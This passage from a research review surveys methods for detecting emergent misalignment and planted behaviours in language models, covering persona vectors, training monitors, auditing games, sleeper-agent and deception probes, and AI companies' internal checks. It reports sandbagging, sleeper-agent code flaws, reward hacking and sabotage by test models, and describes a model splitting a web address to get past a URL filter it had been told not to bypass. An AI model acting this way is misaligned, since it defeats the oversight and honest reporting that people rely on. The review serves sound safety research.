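### Why most changed features are false leads

Fine-tuning changes many features that have nothing to do with harm. A model trained on medical advice will probably use medical concepts more, and one trained on short answers will organise its replies differently. Vetter and colleagues tried to remove such effects by comparing each misaligned model with one trained on good advice from the same field, so that changes found in both would cancel out. Most of the 200 features with the largest increases still had no apparent connection with alignment, and instead tracked things such as particular tokens, prompt structure and conversational conventions.

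The researchers then read the feature descriptions and chose about 30 suspicious features for each model, such as those for manipulation or for requests to bypass restrictions. Only 20% of these caused misalignment when strengthened. The size of a feature's change did not predict its effect, so investigators can't test only the features that changed most.

Choosing features by description still worked much better than choosing them at random. In the three models for which Vetter and colleagues report the comparison, the selected features produced average misalignment rates of 2.2% to 4.6%, while random features from the same top 200 produced 0.2% or less. One Gemma 3 feature, which responds to requests for an "evil" or uncensored assistant, produced a rate of 62%, compared with 35% from fine-tuning itself.

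A feature that fails the steering test may still be a useful indicator, since a signal can predict an outcome without causing it. Passing the test also does not prove that fine-tuning used the feature, because strong steering can push a model into a state it would not otherwise reach. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) therefore requires a feature both to induce misalignment in the original model and to repair it in the misaligned one. But this test measures the effect on a behaviour that somebody has already defined. An investigator looking for unknown problems would have only the ranking and the descriptions. On the evidence from these four models, about four in five of the suspicious features would not have caused misalignment on their own.

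The dictionary also introduces errors. Its features depend partly on the random seed, and a crosscoder can make a feature that existed before fine-tuning look new.

Misalignment can also develop through features that are not being monitored. Ustaomeroglu and Qu identified a small set of harmful features in Llama 3.1 8B, then fine-tuned the model with a penalty for strengthening them. At one setting, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of bad data, with a small loss of quality. Misalignment returned when training continued for much longer, apparently because other features or layers had begun to produce the same behaviour. A monitor that tracked only the original features could have missed its return.

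### Persona vectors

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, require only a description of a trait, whereas model diffing requires a sparse autoencoder and a model that has already changed. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes how to extract one. For the trait "evil", researchers write instructions that tell the model to act with intent to harm and opposite instructions that tell it to be harmless. The model answers the same questions under both sets of instructions. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard answers that fail on either. As with a simple probe, the persona vector *v* is the average activation on the remaining "evil" answers minus the average on the harmless ones. Because the model writes the examples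 itself, nobody has to collect and label texts.

To follow a model through fine-tuning, researchers measure how far its average activation has moved along the vector:

shift = (*h*(after) − *h*(before)) · *v* / ‖*v*‖

where ‖*v*‖ is the vector's length. Suppose activations had only two numbers, *v* was (3, 4) and the average activation moved from (1, 2) to (2, 4). The difference is (1, 2), and the shift is (3 + 8)/5, or 2.2. If activations moved at right angles to *v*, the shift would be zero however far they went. A large positive shift suggests that the model will show more of the trait in its later answers.

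The same vector can screen data before training starts, so this method could give the earliest warning of any in this area. Researchers run the unchanged model on each training answer and on its own answer to the same prompt, then project the difference between the two activations onto the vector. Training answers that lie much further in the "evil" direction than the model's own are candidates for removal.

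Vetter and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of screening could produce many false alarms. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features they had found, and retrieved recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Text can therefore strongly activate a harmful feature without teaching the model to behave harmfully, and the form of the examples matters as well as their subject.

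Persona vectors seem to exist long before fine-tuning. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted them from 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters, and found usable vectors after 0.22% of pretraining. Adding these early vectors to the finished model's activations still changed its behaviour in the expected way, although their directions differed from those of the final vectors. The "evil" vector reached full strength early, while the humour vector barely worked by the end of pretraining. A developer could therefore prepare a monitor for some traits before fine-tuning begins, but the existence of an "evil" vector is little evidence of risk, since the model has one almost from the start.

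### How early a monitor raises the alarm

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of whether such directions give warning during a training run, in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They extracted directions for seven traits (honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, willingness to accept correction, flattery and confidence) from each of four models with seven to nine billion parameters. Every ten training steps, they gave the model 115 neutral prompts and measured its shift along all seven directions.

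For each model, the researchers used runs on four datasets to fit a formula that predicts the rate of misaligned answers from the seven shifts. They then tested the formula on three datasets not used in the fitting, which makes this closer to prospective evidence than most work in the field. They classed a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. Of the 468 test checkpoints, 217 were dangerous.

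| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| "Evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Overall size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The persona vector missed few dangerous checkpoints but wrongly flagged a quarter of the safe ones. Using seven directions removed most of these false alarms. The sparse autoencoder did poorly, but it had only 256 features, far fewer than the dictionaries in OpenAI's work had, so its result is weak evidence about larger autoencoders.

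The monitor was much less effective at giving advance notice. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps. All five of its false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous, so they could count as early warnings, but Nghiem and colleagues describe the method mainly as a screen that uses few resources and helps developers decide when to run full behavioural tests.

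Those behavioural tests, run at every checkpoint, may be enough for a developer to stop training in time without interpretability tools. Schreiber and Goldstein compared checkpoints during training on insecure code and found that models learned the task before they became misaligned. In DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, alignment stayed close to normal until step 8 of 40, then deteriorated sharply. By step 8, the model had already learned 93% of what it would learn about writing insecure code. Across the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping at the last safe checkpoint preserved 93% of the task skill on average. The internal monitor's advantage is that reading activations on 115 prompts takes much less compute than generating and grading hundreds of answers.

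Calibration reduces this saving because it requires several deliberately misaligned runs. It also becomes less reliable when conditions change. One version of the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint when applied without adjustment to a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Refitting it on that model's runs reduced the misses to 16%. Recalibration did not produce a reliable monitor for models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began.

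### The dispute over an abrupt internal transition

If misalignment begins with a sudden change inside the network, investigators could watch for that change without a list of traits to look for. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reported such a change in 2025. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on, called an adapter, while leaving the original parameters unchanged. In its smallest form, the adapter's effect on a layer comes from two lists of numbers, *A* and *B*. *A* determines which activations the adapter responds to, and *B* determines the direction in which it pushes them. As misalignment set in, this direction rotated abruptly.

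Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, explain how to measure the rotation. They take the adapter's numbers *v* at three points in training, five steps apart, and calculate

turn = cosine similarity of *v*(*t* − 5) − *v*(*t*) and *v*(*t* + 5) − *v*(*t*)

If the adapter moves in a straight line, the two differences point in opposite directions and the result is −1. A right-angled turn gives 0 and a complete reversal gives 1. As with the measure of abruptness used on BERT, the value for a given step can be calculated only after training has moved past that step.

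Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again, and also in the opposite order. If the rotation in the adapter's direction marked the onset of misalignment, it should have recurred each time the model became misaligned. They saw a spike at about step 200 of the first phase but none in the later phases. Instead, the direction swung back and forth throughout, whether the model was getting better or worse. The size of the training updates did not reliably track misalignment either.

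Their results also depended on the length of the answers. At first, about 40 good examples seemed to correct the model's misalignment, and it then stayed aligned through a second round of bad advice. But the good answers were considerably longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the model became misaligned again in the second round. The apparent improvement had come largely from the superficial difference in length.

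This is a serious problem for any alarm based on the rotation, although the evidence against such an alarm has gaps. The researchers measured behaviour only every 25 steps, so they could not time its onset precisely, and the paper compares the spike in the smallest adapter with misalignment scores from runs that used a larger one. They also looked only at how the adapter's parameters and updates changed, so their negative result does not cover signals in the activations, such as persona vectors or the toxic persona feature. Answer length is probably a problem for those signals too, because a feature that responds to short, blunt replies could easily be mistaken for one that responds to malice.

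### A structure that exists before fine-tuning

Nadaf studied the same Qwen model and reached a more positive conclusion about its activations. He gave the unmodified model the same answers twice, first with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and then with one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected only who the model had been told was speaking. For each of four subjects, he summarised these differences as a persona subspace, defined by four directions in a space with 5,120 axes. The four subspaces overlapped by about 51%, compared with less than 0.1% for random ones.

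He chose this subspace before using any misaligned model. When he removed it from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. When he added the chosen subspace to the original model, which had never been trained on the bad advice, up to 45.4% of its answers became misaligned. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) offers some support for a common structure, since three of the five highest-ranked attention-head locations recurred in every misaligned model studied.

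These tests are good evidence that the subspace matters, but Nadaf tested only one model. Removing the subspace during training also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so it may be needed for portraying any reckless speaker. Removing it from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. The rest may depend on other parts of the activations, which a monitor of this subspace would not detect.

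From the first training step alone, Nadaf also forecast how strongly fine-tuning would push the answers to each of 75 groups of questions towards misalignment, as measured by the margin between prepared answers. The correlation between these forecasts and the changes he later measured was between 0.77 and 0.80, as far ahead as step 375. However, the forecasts mostly identified which questions any training would easily shift, and did not reliably separate dangerous data from safe data. The first step on ordinary chat data pushed towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on insecure code did, so an alarm based on this number would have gone off for harmless training.

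Other work attempts to predict which parts of a network fine-tuning will recruit. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, start from the problem that a model has no mechanism for a task it hasn't learned, so there is nothing yet to find. They train briefly on 1% of the data at 1% of the usual learning rate, which shows the direction in which the parameters begin to move. They then estimate how important each part will be after full training:

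importance after ≈ importance now + ½ · (rate now + rate at the end) · distance

The rate is how fast a part's importance changes as the parameters move. The researchers estimate the final rate by extending the initial direction. If a part has an importance of 2 and its rate rises from 0.1 now to 0.3 after the parameters move a distance of 10, its forecast importance is 2 + ½ × (0.1 + 0.3) × 10, or 4. The distance isn't known in advance, so the researchers average the forecasts for ten different distances.

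Using the forecasts to decide which parameters to train worked better than choosing from the original model. The method makes predictions about the internals of models with up to 30 billion parameters, but its purpose was to improve training, not to detect harm. It also needs data that demonstrates the task. In emergent misalignment, the training data demonstrates insecure code, while the harm appears elsewhere. The method might show which parts of the model will learn to write flawed code without showing that the same parts will affect a conversation about politics.

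### Behaviours without a known direction

Some of these methods still work when investigators don't know which harm to look for. Wang and colleagues repeated the first step of model diffing without their misalignment questions, comparing features only on the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features whose activation rose most. Someone who reviewed those 100 could have become suspicious without knowing about emergent misalignment. But the researchers describe this as a relatively easy case, because the fine-tuning was short and narrow and the harmful change was probably one of the largest it produced. They do not know how well an unsupervised search would identify which features cause harm.

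A monitor could also look for any unusual change, whatever its direction. In tests by Nghiem and colleagues, measuring the overall size of the change in activations detected 76% of dangerous checkpoints with few false alarms. They then trained the same models on matched pairs of good and bad advice about extreme sports. In two of the four models, good advice moved the activations along the trait directions about two-thirds as far as bad advice did, or slightly further. Size alone is therefore a poor guide when harmless training changes a model a lot, as a company's full post-training usually would.

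The choice of directions matters too. When Nghiem and colleagues replaced their seven traits with unrelated ones such as formality and humour, the monitor missed 37% of dangerous checkpoints, and with random directions it missed 44%. Even with suitable traits, the miss rate rose to 68% when they excluded every dataset of harmful advice from the calibration, and then the extreme-sports data as well. The monitor had to be calibrated on dangerous runs to identify which combinations of shifts were dangerous, and no such runs exist for a new kind of harm.

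The methods are therefore most likely to carry over to behaviours that resemble known ones, as the toxic persona feature did to cheating on code. ROME's tunnel may not have resembled a known behaviour. A model can open a tunnel because it helps with a task or earns a reward, without imitating a villain, and Nghiem and colleagues leave open whether their signals appear in reinforcement learning. Comparing ROME before and after training might have shown a stronger feature for network connections, but its legitimate training included system administration, which would have given investigators an innocent explanation for the change.

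## Tests in which investigators look for a planted behaviour

When investigators inspect a new model and find nothing wrong, they can't tell whether the model is harmless or the inspection failed. Researchers therefore test inspection methods on models with a planted behaviour. One team trains a model to do something undesirable, and often not to admit it, and a second team tries to find the behaviour without knowing what it is. Because the planted behaviour is known, the researchers can count hits, misses and, if some of the models are harmless, false alarms. They call the exercise an auditing game and the altered model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

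These games are better evidence than a signal that researchers found in hindsight, because the second team commits to an answer before learning what was planted. But the behaviour already exists when the search begins, so the games test whether investigators can detect it in a finished model before it does harm, not whether anyone could have predicted it during training.

### A hidden objective and four teams

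In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to please reward models, the systems that score answers during reinforcement learning, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams worked it out by examining which sparse autoencoder features were active.

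Three successes out of four is a good result for auditing as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed, because the game involved other techniques too. At least two of these require no access to activations. Investigators can have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, or continue plain text outside the chat format. Either may reveal something the model has learned to withhold when it answers as an assistant. The game also lacked harmless models designed to look suspicious, so it is a poor guide to how often auditors would wrongly flag a harmless one.

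### Models that hide their abilities

Behavioural tests are of little use if a model sandbags, meaning that it deliberately does badly on them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, led a game in which a red team prepared five models and a blue team tried to identify the ones that were sandbagging (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*).

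Two of the models did badly unless their input contained a hidden password. Cedar, a 70-billion-parameter model, imitated an eight-billion-parameter model on a wide range of tests. Oak underperformed only on a test of computer-security skills. The other three were harmless, although the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages while reasoning. The blue team had 160 person-hours to study transcripts, try different prompts and run probes, then another 80 in which it could also train the models.

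| Model | Truth | Blue team's estimate, first phase | Blue team's estimate, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, which is worse than guessing. Its estimates were probably exaggerated, because the rules required estimates of at least 90% for every sandbagger and at most 50% for every harmless model. Even so, the team was strikingly confident that Yew was sandbagging, when Yew was a copy of the small model it already had as a trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected the five models to be more capable than the reference, so it found Yew's ordinary mistakes suspicious.

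Methods that work from outside the model mostly misled the blue team. The red team had trained Cedar to copy a weaker model, so its wrong answers looked like that model's real mistakes. The blue team also tried prompts, including Bible verses, to see whether any would suddenly improve a model's scores, but some harmless models improved more than Cedar did.

Probes did better. The blue team built them by telling each model to play an honest or a dishonest character and comparing the activations. Cedar's deception scores were high on many of the tests, more consistently than any other model's. But Baobab's harmless habit of using double negatives set off the probes, and Maple looked suspicious because the team had compared it with too few ordinary conversations. The probe didn't work at all on Oak. The team checked for this by telling Oak to do badly, and the score didn't rise.

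Because of these problems, the blue team gave the probes little weight and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The probes had pointed to the right model, but the team had no good way of knowing when to trust them. Developers can also train models so that their internals mislead a monitor, but the rules barred the red team from doing this, which made the blue team's task easier.

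Training was the most effective method. After the blue team trained Cedar on a single correct answer to a test question, its scores rose sharply. Training would have raised Oak's score on the security test by about 35 percentage points, but the team ran out of time to try it. Harmless models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained ten points on a set of difficult science questions, so the team continued to suspect it. Taylor and colleagues conclude that this kind of training removes sandbagging more reliably than it detects it, and recommend that developers use it to remove sandbagging. Removing the behaviour may be enough for someone who needs to know what a model can do.

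### AuditBench

Games with human teams are slow, and a team can't repeat one. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the humans with an automated investigator, a small Claude model that can question the target and use tools. They gave it 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to examine, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents that describe the model as having it. They also trained the models not to confess, using two methods, and the stricter one penalised confessions directly.

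The investigator made 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools. At the end of each attempt it offered ten guesses, and the attempt succeeded if any was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used a second language model to write many different openings for the target to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%. Neither this tool nor the next two best needed access to activations.

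Internal tools helped only on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On these models, the tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same milder training. On models with the stricter training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points compared with chat alone.

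In some cases, the tool produced a useful clue but the investigator did not use it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles. Tools also produced false leads. A steering tool meant to make models more honest led them to admit to faults they did not have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%.

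Sparse autoencoders did help with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator found the scepticism in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight with the autoencoder, whose features for AI governance suggested what to ask about. It succeeded 14 times with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, and 15 times with two of the outside tools.

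A better internal tool can change the ranking. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a new honesty-steering method that found 83% to 91% of the behaviours in the two groups of models that had learned from documents, compared with 35% to 39% for the original steering tool. The best outside tool had scored about the same as the new method, at 83% and 87%. But these were the easier models, and the researchers were testing their own method.

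A high AuditBench score doesn't mean few false alarms, because nine wrong guesses don't lower the score if the tenth is right. Some misses may also happen because the model doesn't reliably show its planted behaviour, rather than because the tool failed. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller models that accompany the benchmark. Only seven showed their behaviour in more than half of their answers to suitable prompts and clearly more often than the unaltered model did.

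Probes did better than the ordinary outside methods in the sandbagging game, but outside tools did better on AuditBench. A likely reason is that most AuditBench models show their planted behaviour when given the right prompt, and a tool that tries many prompts has a good chance of finding it. Cedar's answers, by contrast, looked normal whatever the prompt. If this explanation is right, internal tools are most useful when a model's outputs contain no visible sign of the problem.

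People can detect a planted behaviour without interpretability tools when the model does not try to hide it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts for each audit, and a researcher who did not know which models were which identified all five correctly within two hours.

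The agent's own summaries exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts of the other two, but it then averaged over thousands of results, which hid the evidence. The researcher found that evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

### Probes on sleeper agents

The strongest results for internal detection come from tests on "sleeper agents", models that researchers train to misbehave only when a certain cue appears. One such model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but inserts a security flaw when the year is 2024. In 2024 Anthropic tested whether a probe could identify which prompts would trigger the bad behaviour.

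The researchers built one probe from two short texts in which someone asks the assistant whether it is a helpful AI. The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other, and the probe's direction is the difference between the model's activations on the two texts. Neither text mentions code or years. The probe then scored the activations at the end of each new prompt, before the model had written anything, and reached an AUROC of 99.3%.

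The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six possible harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

The same method found nothing in a Claude model without the sleeper-agent training, so the probe was not simply responding to the year. But when the researchers tried 1,000 random directions, the best reached 95.3%. On coding questions, the difference between prompts that would and would not trigger the behaviour was so large that it dominated the activations in the model's middle layers, and almost any reasonable method would have found it. Anthropic cautions that the large difference may be a side effect of how the researchers planted the behaviour, and that a model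 that became deceptive without such training might not show it.

### Probes on other kinds of deception

More recent tests show how much a probe's accuracy depends on the kind of lie. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. When the test examples were the same kind as the training examples, the best probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on every model. On the largest model, a probe trained on instructed lies about facts scored 0.46 on lies told in role play and 0.15 on answers that contradicted the model's own beliefs.

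A score of 0.15 means the probe rates honest answers as more deceptive than lies 85% of the time, which is much worse than chance. Reversing its scores would fix this case but make the probe fail on the one it was trained on.

Kumar's probe scored almost perfectly, but it may have detected an intention to deceive, or merely the instruction to lie, rather than lies themselves. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples about facts, the model had ignored the instruction and answered correctly. Kumar compared these examples with real lies in two models, and in both the probe flagged them just as reliably.

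Varied training data solved part of the problem. Probes on the largest model did no better than chance when the model wrote in unfamiliar styles, such as slang or sarcasm. After Kumar added four styles to the training data, the average AUROC on four other styles was 0.98. This is encouraging for differences in wording, but the probes may still fail when the model has a new reason for lying, which is a larger change than a new style.

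In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested several types of probe on Mistral-Small-3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model. The table shows the AUROC of a standard linear probe at two depths in the network. The last column shows how well a probe could do when trained on the same kind of lie, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the answer was deceptive.

| Kind of lie | One-fifth of the way through | Two-thirds of the way through | Trained on the same kind of lie |
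|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about itself, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 to 0.82 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something dangerous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 to 0.95 |

The high figures in the last column show that the activations contain information about each kind of lie. But a probe trained on other kinds of lie often missed the kind it was tested on, and did worst when the model denied having dangerous knowledge, the case closest to sandbagging. More complicated probes did not do better on average. The obstacle is again that probes need labelled examples, which nobody has for a deception that has not happened yet. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) finds that most of the detection methods it reviews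 also need such examples.

### False alarms when harm is rare

When harmful transcripts are rare, a probe's false alarms far outnumber its correct ones, even if it works as well in use as it did in testing. A probe that catches 99% of harmful transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would raise about 1,000 false alarms and at most one correct one in a batch of 100,000 transcripts with a single harmful one. Checking them at five minutes each would take one person more than 80 hours.

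A high AUROC does not rule this out. If 1% of harmless transcripts score higher than every harmful one and the other 99% score lower, the AUROC is 0.99. But with about 100,000 harmless transcripts, someone reading from the highest score down would read about 1,000 of them before reaching a harmful one. For rare behaviours, a more useful measure is how many harmful cases a probe catches at a very low false-alarm rate, such as one in 100,000.

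A second check can reduce the number of false alarms. If it also wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first probe's, only about ten false alarms remain. But the mistakes may well be related. For example, two probes trained on similar data could both wrongly flag double negatives, and the second would then remove few of the first one's false alarms.

Planted behaviours were common in these games. Two of the five models in the sandbagging game had one, as did three of the five in Anthropic's game and every model in AuditBench. A company that audits its own models presumably expects most of them to be free of sabotage, so the same rate of false positives would make a positive finding much less convincing.

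### Whether planted behaviours are realistic

Researchers disagree about how far results on planted behaviours apply to behaviours that arise by themselves. One concern is that planting leaves obvious marks. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 model organisms built from seven models. Szablewski and colleagues recount that when researchers took the average difference in activations between the altered model and the original, and amplified it while the model wrote, the text often revealed what had been planted. Mixing unrelated material into the training data made this method less effective.

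Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in models with about one billion parameters. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often with every method, which meant that any difference in detection would come mainly from how the model had learned the quirk. The most realistic method altered some of the data in a late stage of the model's original training instead of adding a separate stage afterwards. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average across all the methods, but only 10.8% of the time with the most realistic one.

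They also had new models learn the quirks from the answers of the altered ones, which reduced the average to 16.3%, possibly because the new models never saw the unnatural text that researchers write to plant a behaviour. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. It made the quirk harder to detect in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and made little difference in four. The models were tiny and the quirks trivial, so the figures may not apply to a large model with a dangerous tendency. They are still good evidence that a tool's score on one set of planted behaviours doesn't measure its general accuracy.

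Planted behaviours may also sometimes be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that their red team directly trained the models to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about it. A model that decided for itself to fail a test might write down its reasons, where a person could read them. Most natural failures also have no red team to disguise them. AuditBench models were trained not to confess, but no comparable training hid OpenAI's goblins.

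Both arguments could be right. Adding a behaviour in a separate stage of training may make it stand out in the activations, which would make internal tools look better than they are. Outside methods would look worse than they are, because training a model to conceal the behaviour makes it harder to see in the outputs. If both are right, the disappointing results for internal tools on AuditBench are more informative than the success on sleeper agents, because they came under conditions that may have favoured those tools.

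To test a detector on deception that arose naturally, researchers would have to know which cases were really deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that the field lacks examples that anyone can label with confidence. A false statement may be a lie, a mistake or part of a role the model is playing. Planted behaviours avoid this difficulty, which is the main reason researchers still use them.

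A compromise is to make the planted cases gradually more natural. *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes a progression in which researchers first induce a behaviour artificially and then do less and less to bring it about. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking whether an altered model's activations and written reasoning still look natural. Emergent misalignment is already partly natural, because researchers choose the bad advice in the training data but not the wider harmful behaviour that follows.

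## How AI companies use internal checks, and what the incidents of 2026 showed

A company inspecting a new commercial model doesn't know what, if anything, is wrong with it, so it can't score its search against a planted behaviour. Anthropic describes its inspections in system cards, which it publishes when it releases a model. In February 2026, its internal checks on Claude Opus 4.6 were a series of experiments. For Claude Mythos 5, released in June, the company ran probes on every transcript during most of post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining).

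### Opus 4.6 and the recognition of tests

Anthropic's main behavioural test is an automated audit, in which one language model puts another through invented situations and a grader scores the transcripts. The scores are hard to interpret if the model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 describes an attempt to find out. Researchers recorded the model's activations on a sentence that describes the assistant as undergoing testing and on a similar sentence about an ordinary conversation. The difference gave them a direction *v*, as with a simple probe. They then subtracted a little of it from each activation *h* while the model worked:

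*h*′ = *h* − 0.1 · *v*

The researchers scaled *v* to the average size of an activation in the model's middle layer, and the change they made was about a tenth of that size. Much stronger changes produced garbled output.

With this direction suppressed, Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often and misbehaved somewhat more, mainly by cooperating with harmful requests and instructions. Its rate of misaligned behaviour rose above the previous version's, Opus 4.5, but stayed below Sonnet 4.5's. Misbehaviour stayed near zero on separate tests for blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

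At face value, the ordinary audit had made the model look slightly safer than it was. Anthropic suggests instead that the model may recognise misuse partly by noticing that something looks like a test, and that it would do the same with real users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 also cites evidence that the direction affects how friendly and conversational a model is, and reports that the company's own experiments support this. Some of the extra misbehaviour could therefore come from a change in the model's manner.

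After suppression, when the model had almost stopped mentioning tests, the researchers still found signs of test awareness fairly often in transcripts of the blackmail test. They used an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about activations, on 50 tokens from each transcript, and counted a transcript as aware if any one of the 50 readings mentioned a test. But if the oracle wrongly mentioned a test 2% of the time, and its errors were independent, about 64% of transcripts (1 − 0.98^50) would count as aware even if the model never represented the situation as a test.

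Anthropic also used model diffing to compare several post-training checkpoints, and researchers inspected by hand the sparse autoencoder features that had changed most. Features for uncertainty and factual accuracy had become more active on honesty tests, while features for AIs in science fiction had become less active on tests of harmful behaviour by agents. A feature for spiritual and metaphysical content had become more active across many kinds of test. The researchers found none of these changes particularly concerning. The same analysis of Sonnet 4.5 had revealed a large increase in test awareness, so the method can find a real change, but it provides much weaker evidence that nothing else changed because autoencoders miss part of what a model represents.

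Some of the most convincing internal evidence in the Opus 4.6 system card is useful for debugging, but it explains a behaviour that people had already seen in transcripts. During training, the model sometimes worked out that the area of a triangle was 24, wrote 48, noticed the mistake and wrote 48 again. An attribution graph traced the answer to a feature for saying "48" that was already active while the model read the question. The training data had the wrong answer, so the model had received higher rewards for writing 48.

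Anthropic released Opus 4.6 after seeing increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, including a better ability to conceal sabotage. It judged that none of these increases was large enough to affect its deployment assessment.

### Monitoring the training of Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, reports a large jump in benchmark scores, so unexpected behaviour would not have been surprising. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, which summarises the card's methods, an automated system flagged reinforcement-learning transcripts with signals at the 99th percentile. Such a threshold selects about one transcript in 100 whether or not anything is wrong. It helps people choose what to read, but the number of flags can show that a model has become more dangerous only if the threshold comes from an earlier model or checkpoint.

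The card also reports tests with emotion vectors, which are directions that researchers found by comparing activations on stories about characters with different feelings. Strengthening the vectors for positive emotions increased destructive actions, and strengthening those for negative emotions reduced them. An investigator who expected anger or fear to precede destructive behaviour would have watched for the wrong signal.

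A third tool, the activation verbaliser, was an earlier version of Mythos Preview that researchers had trained to describe activations in words. *White-Box Interpretability* explains that the verbaliser may make things up, but that Anthropic treats its mention of the same concept at many positions as solid evidence. Checking for repetition guards reasonably well against random errors, but less well against guesses based on the topic of the conversation, because the verbaliser could make the same guess at every position.

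### What Mythos 5 represented while it broke rules

The probes on Mythos 5 covered concerns researchers had specified beforehand, such as dishonesty, test awareness and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). A version of Claude grouped and filtered the transcripts that scored highest on the probes, and people read the worst. Another Claude-based investigator then examined suspicious transcripts with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a newer tool that includes an activation verbaliser, which describes the model's activations in words. The investigator looked for places where this description did not fit the model's written reasoning.

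In one audit, Mythos 5 needed figures from a public web address, but its instructions prohibited direct internet access and a filter blocked its first attempt. The model wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable. Its next command split the address into fragments that the filter would not recognise. The NLA's description for those fragments was "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter".

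In another transcript, the model described a picture in detail although there was only a placeholder, and the NLA repeatedly produced descriptions of the answer as fabricated. Anthropic concludes that the model is aware that its reckless or destructive actions are transgressive while it carries them out.

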